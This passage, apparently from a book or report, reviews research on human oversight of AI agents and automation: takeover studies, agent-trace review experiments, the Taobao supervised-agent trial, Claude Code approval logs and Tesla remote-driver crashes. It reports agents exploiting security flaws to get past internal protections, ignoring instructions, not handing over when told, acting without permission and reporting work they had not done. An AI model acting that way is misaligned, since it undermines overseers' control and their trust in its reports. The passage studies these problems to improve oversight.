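The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness, the picture that an operator needs, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the invented record migration, an operator who sees that the output has stopped has reached the first level. At the second level, the operator would realise that 6,000 records are already in the new database and that another batch may still be on its way. At the third, the operator would foresee that a second run will create duplicates.

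Someone who only watches an agent may be looking away when its output stops. They may see every tool call without connecting the calls to the goal, because they didn't choose them. And since they have no plan of their own, they have no expectation to compare with the agent's next action. Researchers call the resulting handicap the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored whether dividing a control task between a person and a computer could remedy the problem by keeping the person involved.

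On average, more automation seems to make takeovers worse. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. It used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 if a result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time and 0 if there is no trend. The average was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, and −0.29 for situation awareness. These correlations show how consistently performance fell, but not how far. The losses were most likely when the automation went beyond helping people analyse information and began to help them choose actions. Software agents are well past that point, since they choose their actions and carry them out.

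In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the 18 experiments used laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Only four tested people other than students, and those four show little sign of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automation. The operators' situation awareness improved as automation increased, but their task performance and workload showed no trend.

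This is a good reason not to apply the averages to experts, but it doesn't show that experts avoid the trade-off. Only one of the studies that Jamieson and Skraaning list, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people did once they had to return to manual work, and it found no effect of automation. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore reasonable for beginners on simple tasks, but there is hardly any evidence either way for professionals when automation breaks down.

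### Fast reactions and poor recoveries

Car makers have studied takeovers closely because a driver may have only a few seconds to take control when a self-driving system reaches its limits. Zhang et al. (2019) divide the driver's response into perceiving the takeover request, processing the information, choosing what to do, getting hands and feet into position, and acting.

Some of these stages can overlap, so a driver may be ready to steer before knowing where to steer. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, tested this idea in a simulator at the car maker Daimler, where Zeeb and Schrauf worked. Their 89 drivers did a distracting visual task while the car drove itself behind another vehicle. That vehicle suddenly changed lanes to avoid a broken-down car, leaving the drivers about five to six and a half seconds to avoid a collision while passing traffic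 blocked the next lane. The researchers grouped the drivers by how they had divided their gaze between the task and the road. Those in the high-risk group reacted late and more often inappropriately, but they got their hands and feet into position as quickly as the others.

In a 2016 follow-up, Zeeb and colleagues compared distracted drivers with attentive ones. Of 79 drivers, 68 wrote emails, read the news or watched videos while the car drove, and 11 had no other task. On a curve with faded lane markings, the system prompted the driver to take over and switched off after four seconds if the driver hadn't acted. A simulated gust of wind then pushed the car to the left.

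The distracted drivers put their hands on the wheel about as fast as the attentive ones, though with only 11 attentive drivers, the experiment could have missed a small delay. Some of the distracted drivers then steered worse. Over ten seconds, attentive drivers averaged 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane, compared with 28 for those who had been reading and 29 for those who had been watching a video. The difference was modest, and nobody crashed. Among drivers who steered or braked before the four seconds ran out, video watchers took 3.0 seconds and attentive drivers 1.9, which suggests that the extra time went into working out what to do.

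Attentive drivers had a further advantage at a lane closure later in the drive, where the car began to slow about a kilometre before it requested a takeover. Of the attentive drivers, 36 percent took over before the request, compared with 11 percent of those writing an email, 5 percent of those watching a video and none of those reading. The drivers who took over early had probably guessed that a request was coming, which is an example of projection.

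Drivers rated email as the most distracting task and video as the least, but their ratings had no clear relation to how well they took over.

Pressing Escape or opening a terminal is an agent operator's equivalent of grabbing the wheel. A company that measures only how quickly its staff respond to an agent's escalation will learn little about whether they respond correctly. The timing and form of the request may also matter. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports two studies of drivers occupied with other tasks. It recommends adapting takeover requests to the driver, for example by allowing more time and using a head-up display when there is no immediate hazard.

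### Finding errors in an agent's trace

An operator often returns to an agent after it has finished and must decide whether the result is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

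The first study tested the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer. In another task, the agent made two additions to a food order but the log showed three, and the participant believed the log.

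The researchers then tried three handmade summaries of finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's steps, the citation version linked statements in a text to screenshots, and the specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gaps.

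Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. Bainbridge thought monitors would have to fall back on this kind of judgement, but it misses any sensible step that the agent carried out badly.

The display in the final study combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

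| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

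g = J · (average with the new display − average with the ordinary display) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically lie from their average. Participants who found an error took 41 seconds less with the new display, and dividing this difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio. Multiplying it by J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for this and gives −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but an operator can't judge from these labels whether saving 41 seconds out of four and a half minutes is worthwhile.

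The confidence intervals show how little a study with 12 people can establish. Each interval covers roughly the true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for the time to find an error extends from a large saving to a slight delay. The interval for accuracy extends from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study can't rule out either benefit or harm from the display. Only the interval for confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and it barely does so. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

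The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the ordinary display. The new display may have helped people find errors faster, but it did not lead them to find more.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it had wrongly recorded as complete still got one. The researchers also note that many participants opened the browser and did the task themselves, which may have made the results for the different displays more similar. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, so the choice of display might matter more there.

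### Checks that could not have found the defect

People can also miss errors while they are testing an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which means it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

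Two tasks for each of 36 people make 72 silent defects, of which 71 had usable results. The table shows what became of them.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Participant tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
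| Participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to write code that calculated what a member owed, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, and testing a cancelled charge wouldn't. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person needs a specific idea of what might be wrong. Several participants asked the agent to check its own code or handle unusual cases, which left it to the agent to work out what might be wrong, even though they were supposed to be checking its work.

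Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they handed in work without fixing the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

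Programming skill seemed to help, but experience with agents did not. Participants who described themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, compared with 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 17 percent for beginners. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument that people need the skills of a job to supervise it. In an interview before the experiment, one regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated all their code.

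People improved during the session. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three, after getting feedback on their earlier work. The share who did any extra checking stayed at about 92 percent, so the improvement came from better tests and from interpreting the results correctly. People got practice and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

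A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. The overall fix rate of 28 out of 71 also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75 percent in one task and 8 percent in another.

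### Finding the fault, choosing the action and trusting the agent

Showing operators an agent's state can help them find a fault, choose what to do about it, and trust the agent to the right degree. A display can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

A plain failure signal gave people the clearest help with finding faults. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily identified the faulty code when the automatic checks failed and a comment named the problem. Microsoft's new display could not give such a signal when the agent had misjudged its own work. A display built from the agent's trace repeats any mistakes in the trace, as happened with the food order, so an operator also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the cart, which showed what the agent had ordered.

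Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee a good response. Three people noticed that the agent had guessed an aquarium price, but none of them found the right answer. In the experiment with nuclear plant operators, better situation awareness was not associated with better task performance. People also need controls that let them act on what they notice. Participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to return to the step with the error, change it and let the agent continue from there. When the agent asked for approval, they wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal.

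An operator with well-calibrated trust is more confident when the agent is right than when it is wrong. When participants in Microsoft's final study accepted an answer with the ordinary display, their average confidence was 5.0 if the answer was correct and 3.6 if it was wrong. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 for correct answers and 4.8 for wrong ones. Doubt was therefore some warning that an answer might be wrong with the ordinary display, and the new display seems to have removed that warning. Each average comes from 11 to 24 judgements, so the pattern needs a larger test, but it is still a reason not to judge a display by how confident its users feel.

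None of these experiments on agents both varied what the agent revealed and measured a takeover in the middle of a failing task. In Microsoft's last two studies, participants judged finished runs and couldn't steer the agent. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could repair the agent's work, but they all used the same interface. Zeeb and colleagues measured live takeovers, but they compared different distractions, not different amounts of information about the car's state. The link between transparency and recovery is therefore still mostly inferred from separate experiments.

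### Who should respond first when software breaks

At many software companies, engineers take turns being on call, available day and night in case something breaks. An alert, known as a page, tells the engineer to investigate. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that agents should now respond first and page a person only when they meet a new kind of fault, with the evidence already gathered. Tane is building a company on this idea.

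Companies set their alerts to ignore weak signs of trouble, such as a service that has become 3 percent slower, to avoid waking engineers too often. Tane's main argument is that an agent could investigate thousands of these signs at little cost and catch some faults before they become serious. Tane also argues that agents now write code faster than people can work out what broke in it, so human investigation limits how fast a team can work. An agent that finds the cause should propose a code change and attach its evidence, and an engineer should approve or reject the change.

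Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects some companies to follow Tane's plan and give agents permission to act without asking, which the agents will need in order to fix problems. They will fix many, but in this scenario they will one day meet a fault that is too complex for them and make it worse by trying to fix it instead of paging someone. People will join only after several failed fixes. They will then have to untangle the original fault from the agents' changes, possibly while the agents are still making new ones.

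Hochstein thinks this will be especially difficult because agents don't behave like human colleagues. The example comes from an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents had used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections while pursuing their goals. An engineer can often guess what a colleague has tried, but may not think to look for something like that. Hochstein expects more capable agents to be harder to predict.

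The disagreement is largely about whether an agent will stop in time, as Tane's plan requires. The handoff experiments give little reason to expect that it will, because some models rarely or never handed over despite instructions to do so. However, those handoffs were meant only to save money, not to contain a dangerous fault.

Much also depends on what the agent is allowed to do before a person arrives. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that has been the first responder to failures in the company's systems for building and testing software. In one example, the agent traced the disappearance of some tests to a setting changed that morning and advised that it was safe to change back. A person made the change, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. This is a company's account of its own product, but it shows that the agent can investigate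 first without having the power to make repairs. A wrong diagnosis would then waste time or mislead the person who acts on it, but the agent couldn't make a series of failed fixes before anyone looked.

Keeping humans in charge of repairs doesn't solve the problem that Bainbridge described. Engineers who hear only about new kinds of fault will get the hardest cases without the routine ones that used to keep them familiar with the system. Their approval may also be a weak safeguard. Participants in the Microsoft studies accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and engineers could easily make the same mistake when a proposed repair comes with a plausible chain of evidence. But Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, and the existing system isn't very safe either, because people are bad at watching for rare faults. Tane is also right that many alerts need nobody's attention.

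Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alert and posts its conclusion before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer concluded anything the agent hadn't. This would be a weak test of the plan, because an alert that people routinely ignore is probably a false alarm most of the time, which makes agreement easy. Engineers who read the agent's conclusion first may also simply adopt it. The comparison would be more informative if engineers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the agent's. The trial would also have to include some serious faults, because Tane and Hochstein disagree about those.

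## Evidence from agents in everyday use

Tane and Hochstein disagree about how agents and people should share the work of keeping software running. Agents and people already share work in customer service and programming, and companies and researchers have begun to publish what happens. Most of this evidence consists of logs, interviews and complaints, but one company ran a randomised experiment on its own staff and customers.

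### A randomised experiment in customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its online marketplace. It covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For the first 14 days, people handled every chat. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent, while the other 345 carried on as before.

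The agent could handle only standardised problems, many of them about payments. It worked out what the customer wanted, asked questions and followed the company's written procedures. Workers in the agent group could watch these chats on a separate screen and take over, but they also had to answer all other chats themselves and had about three open at once on average. Alibaba labelled chats in both groups as eligible or ineligible for the agent, and only 5.8 percent were eligible. These labels let the researchers compare the same kinds of chat with and without the agent.

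| Chats | Duration | Customers returning with the same problem within 7 days | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Eligible for the agent | −15% | No clear change | −0.41 |
| Ineligible | −2% | No clear change | +0.09 |

The agent made eligible chats faster, but customers liked them less. It is less certain whether the agent solved their problems as well as a person would have. The estimated rise in repeat contacts was 2.3 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the same chats by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

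Ratings of the ineligible chats improved even though the agent never handled them. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about 6 seconds less on other things during each one. They also had a financial reason to give these chats any spare attention, since the paper mentions a quality bonus only for ineligible chats. Because 94 percent of chats were ineligible, this small gain offset the agent's poor ratings in the overall average.

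### Three routes to a takeover

Workers took over about 65 percent of the chats that the agent began. One monitoring program called in the worker when the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, for example because the customer had changed the subject. Another called in the worker when the customer's messages showed frustration or doubt. Workers could also take over before either program called them in. In every case, the worker finished the chat.

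Wang and colleagues matched each of these chats with one from the group without the agent. The paired chats had similar problems and opening messages, and went to workers with similar records. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a technical limit | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
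| Takeover after detected frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Takeover by the worker's own decision | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper gives larger savings in time, such as 64.6 percent for chats without a takeover, because it reads changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages. That is nearly right for small changes but not for large ones.)

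Chats that the agent finished alone accounted for all of the time saved and most of the fall in ratings. When each rating change is weighted by its share of chats, they contributed 0.30 points of a total fall of about 0.45. Poor takeovers therefore explain only a minor part of the customers' dissatisfaction. Customers came back no more often after the chats that the agent finished alone, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked the agent's way of talking more than its solutions.

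Chats with technical escalations took longer, but customers ended up as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person from the start, and were about as likely to have their problem solved. When the program detected frustration, the takeover came too late for similar results. Those chats were 50% longer than the chats they were matched with, and had lower ratings and more repeat contacts.

### Late calls and angry customers

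Frustration escalations tended to come late in a chat, after the customer's mood had been worsening for some time. Technical escalations and takeovers that workers started themselves came earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed.

Workers also seem to have tried less hard with the frustrated customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation and 9.9 after a takeover they had chosen. A language model rated the transcripts and classed 44 percent of the workers as proactive with frustrated customers, compared with 57 percent in the other two groups. By its ratings, workers also asked frustrated customers fewer useful questions and offered them less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they thought the chat could no longer be saved.

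That is plausible, but the differences are small and have other possible explanations. A worker who arrives late may have less left to ask, because the customer has already answered the agent's questions. Workers contributed only 43 percent of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65 percent after technical escalations, and the paper also treats this as a sign of low effort. But a late takeover lowers that share however hard the worker tries. Workers took part in almost the same number of exchanges in both groups, at 5.1 and 5.5.

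### Which of these conclusions are causal

Alibaba randomised the workers, so the effects of giving someone this supervised agent are causal. It shortened eligible chats, lowered their ratings and slightly improved the ratings of the rest. (Only 17 percent of chats received a rating, but customers were about equally likely to leave one in both groups.)

The escalations were not randomised. A frustration escalation happens only if the customer becomes frustrated, whereas the matched chats only began in a similar way, and many of those customers presumably stayed calm. Part of the 0.93-point gap would therefore exist even if every worker had taken over perfectly. The evidence for early takeovers has the same weakness, because customers who became angry late in a chat may have had the hardest problems, and an earlier call might not have helped them. Alibaba could test this by randomly varying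 the level of frustration that triggers a call.

The experiment also had no group in which the agent worked without supervision. Its results show how a supervised agent compares with a person, but they can't be used to estimate the recovery and disruption rates that determine whether intervening helps. A customer who gave two stars after a takeover might have given one star or four without it.

Wang and colleagues discuss giving supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner. They point out that these specialists would lose touch with ordinary customer problems and spend their days with angry people. The worry about losing touch comes from Bainbridge. The experiment didn't test either arrangement. The agent dates from May 2024, so a current one would probably need fewer takeovers, though a late call might be just as hard to recover from.

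### How people supervise a coding agent

Usage logs cover many more people than any experiment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user had switched on automatic approval. People who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

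More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. The two trends are compatible because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one in advance and rarely needs to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a problem. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention.

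There are other explanations, some of which the study mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users approved each action partly because that was the default setting. Few people reach 750 sessions, and because the approval figures cover only those who had signed up since September 2025, reaching that number took about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning.

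The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table gives the most common reasons for both kinds of stop.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
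| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing information, which is also the kind of interruption that worked best in the experiments. Some interruptions only stop an unwanted action. In an example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, a user asked for changes to a project's introductory text file and the agent began installing software. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. At least 14 percent of the interruptions in Anthropic's data happened because the user wanted to carry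 on alone, not because of a mistake.

Claude, the model behind the agent, classified the reasons, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sessions to check the classifications. Anthropic also warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, so frequent questions don't show that it can identify when it needs help.

The logs record when people stepped in but not what would have happened otherwise. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models, or staff who had learned to give better instructions, would explain both changes, so the figures do not show that stepping in less made the agent more successful.

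### Approval as a habit

Whether automatic approval reduces safety depends on how carefully people would otherwise read each request. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

A later test provides better evidence. The programmer Simon Willison writes that 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and that partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

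Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, where a program decides which actions the agent may take. The program blocked 89 percent of them, including all but six of those that people had caught. Both the program and the testers missed another 110. Anthropic sells this product, so it has an interest in the result. Real users may also be more careful than paid testers, whose own files are not at risk. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the program.

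In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The February figures on automatic approval predate this change. New users no longer start by approving every action, so the gradual shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent may now look quite different.

People also tend to accept an agent's advice on matters of judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. An operator who steps in to make an important decision may therefore still choose the option the agent favours.

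Closer supervision would also take time that people may not have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents that ask for help often have to wait, and *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. An AI company is an extreme case, but other employers who run many agents per person will face the same limit on people's time.

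### What developers say they do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use agents in their work. Most of the supervision they described took place before or after a run. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. Afterwards, they reviewed the results.

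The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. On small tasks they had little need to, since the agent soon finished and they could check the result. When they did notice trouble during a run, they often did so from indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent started doing things nobody had asked for.

Correcting an agent mid-run often failed. One developer said that an agent kept going wrong even after being given the right information, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Another developer found such corrections unreliable, and Zou and colleagues found the same difficulty in their tests of changed instructions. Restarting avoids this difficulty but can repeat work already done, as in the record migration.

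Reviewing the results was hard because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time trying to understand a program just to change a font size. If they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had also changed other parts. So they relied on shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, and many accepted code because it passed the tests. When they worked in a programming language they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent because they had no way to judge its work. One had released a feature in an unfamiliar language after reading every line and deciding it looked legitimate.

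Laboratory participants who relied on tests in this way missed many defects, but the interviews can't show how often the shortcuts cause harm in practice. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as reasonable ways to cope with more output than anyone can read. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now run for longer, so checking only at the end leaves much more time for an error to spread.

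### Failures that users report

Developers can describe only the failures they have noticed and remember. To find a wider range, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user hadn't wanted, and excluded those in which it was unable to do the task. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. When the researchers compared its labels with their own, it was nearly always right about the failures it identified but missed about a third of those present.

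The most common complaint, at 15.4 percent, was that an agent kept running without making progress. The next most common were that an agent ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 percent), departed from the agreed plan (11.5 percent) or reported work it hadn't done (10.3 percent). Agents took a serious step without asking in 4.2 percent of the failures and asked unnecessarily in 1.2 percent.

These percentages don't show how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and gave each one descriptions of five of the 23 failure types. The number of Reddit reports of a type was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Participants' memories were also a poor guide to how common failures were. Before seeing any descriptions, only half could recall a specific failure of this kind. None mentioned excessive praise or apology from an agent, yet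 13 of the 16 asked about it had experienced it.

Participants tended to expect the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Examples include bypassing a security control and taking a serious step without permission. Unnecessary questions were among the failures they minded least. These ratings are only opinions, from 14 to 17 people for each type of failure. People who said they hadn't experienced a failure rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who said they had, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation. But some of the people who reported no experience of a failure may have experienced it without noticing.

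Participants also described how they dealt with failures. One participant, whose agent had changed far more than it should have, discarded all its changes and made the original repair by hand. This person still rated the failure as only slightly serious and expected to use the agent again. To prevent a repeat, participants most often proposed changing their instructions. After an agent had overstepped its limits, they tended to restrict its permissions, and after a false report, they planned to check its work themselves. Checking can take more time than the agent saves. One Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions wrote that this took several times as long as doing the work alone.

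### Agents that companies design to stop early

Companies can avoid some of these problems by keeping runs short. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in regular or trial use. Of the 60 systems whose builders reported run length, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five.

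These interventions are mostly planned. At one company, for example, the agent recommends a fix for a failing service and engineers carry it out. At another, the agent can read information about a fault and write a report, but can't change anything. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and found that 16 had set the order of tasks in advance and let the agent decide only how to do each one. Builders gave up some capability to make their agents more predictable.

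Short runs make a handoff easier, even if the agent provides no special record of its state, because a person who takes over after five steps has little to read or undo. But people then have to intervene often, and the test of dangerous commands suggests that they read less carefully as the requests add up.

The survey can't show whether short runs made these systems successful. Builders whose agents failed early may have had no system in use to report on, and many participants came from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025 and advise against treating the percentages as fixed. According to Anthropic, the longest runs were already getting longer, with the top 0.1 percent of Claude Code turns going from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

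### People step in when they can see a problem

People seldom watch an agent continuously, whether they are developers with one agent or customer service workers with several chats open. They return to it when it finishes, asks for something or seems to be stuck. Lack of progress was the second most common reason for interrupting Claude Code and the most common complaint on Reddit, and long running times also made developers suspicious.

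A stuck agent is easy to notice, but it isn't necessarily the one that most needs help. An agent that quickly and confidently does something nobody authorised doesn't look stuck. Customer frustration, which Alibaba's monitor looked for, may also appear only after the agent has been failing for a while. Signals like these bring a person in late or for the wrong runs.

Anthropic interprets the rising number of interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor their agents, whereas the interviewed developers said they hardly monitor at all. Both may be right, because someone who glances at the screen every few minutes, or reacts when a run seems slow, could easily interrupt 9 percent of turns without following the agent's work.

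Nearly all of these sources leave out failures that nobody noticed, because people interrupt an agent, post on Reddit or tell an interviewer about a problem only after they notice it. The sources' agreement is therefore weaker support than it seems. Most of the evidence also comes from programming, where people can test the result and often restore an earlier version, so it may not apply to other work.

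Publicly available sessions could fill part of this gap, because outside researchers can read what happened after each interruption. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. The developers published their chat histories or agreed to share them, and they may be more careful than most when they know others can look. Only paired runs could show whether an agent needed the correction it received.

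## Cases in which a person stepped in

Logs and surveys show how often people step in, but rarely what those people could see or what they did next. Accident investigations and crash reports record these details for a handful of events. Some of the systems below, including self-driving taxis, a share-trading program and an airliner's autopilot, are not AI agents in the sense used so far. They are included because official bodies have documented how people took over from them or tried to repair them.

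### Remote drivers and stuck cars

Tesla runs a taxi service with self-driving cars. When a car gets stuck, a remote employee can drive it over a mobile connection at up to 10 mph. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In five of Tesla's reports, a remote driver was in control when the car crashed.

The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025. The car had stopped on a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor, an employee who rides in the car, asked for help. According to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the remote driver gradually sped up, turned towards the left side of the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. The car was travelling at 8 mph. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* adds that the monitor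 had minor injuries and did not go to hospital.

In January 2026, also in Austin, a monitor asked for help with navigation. According to Tesla's narrative in NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the remote driver took over while the car was stationary, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The crash scraped the front left wing and tyre.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026 and became public in July. The car had stopped on a dead-end road with nobody inside. While a remote operator was assisting it, it went onto a grassy slope. NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) records that the operator continued the recovery and the car hit "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph.

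*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two more crashes in August, based on the regulator's September data. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, and the remote driver touched the SUV while moving the car forward at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, a remote driver going through an alley hit a dumpster at about 1 mph while passing between it and a utility pole.

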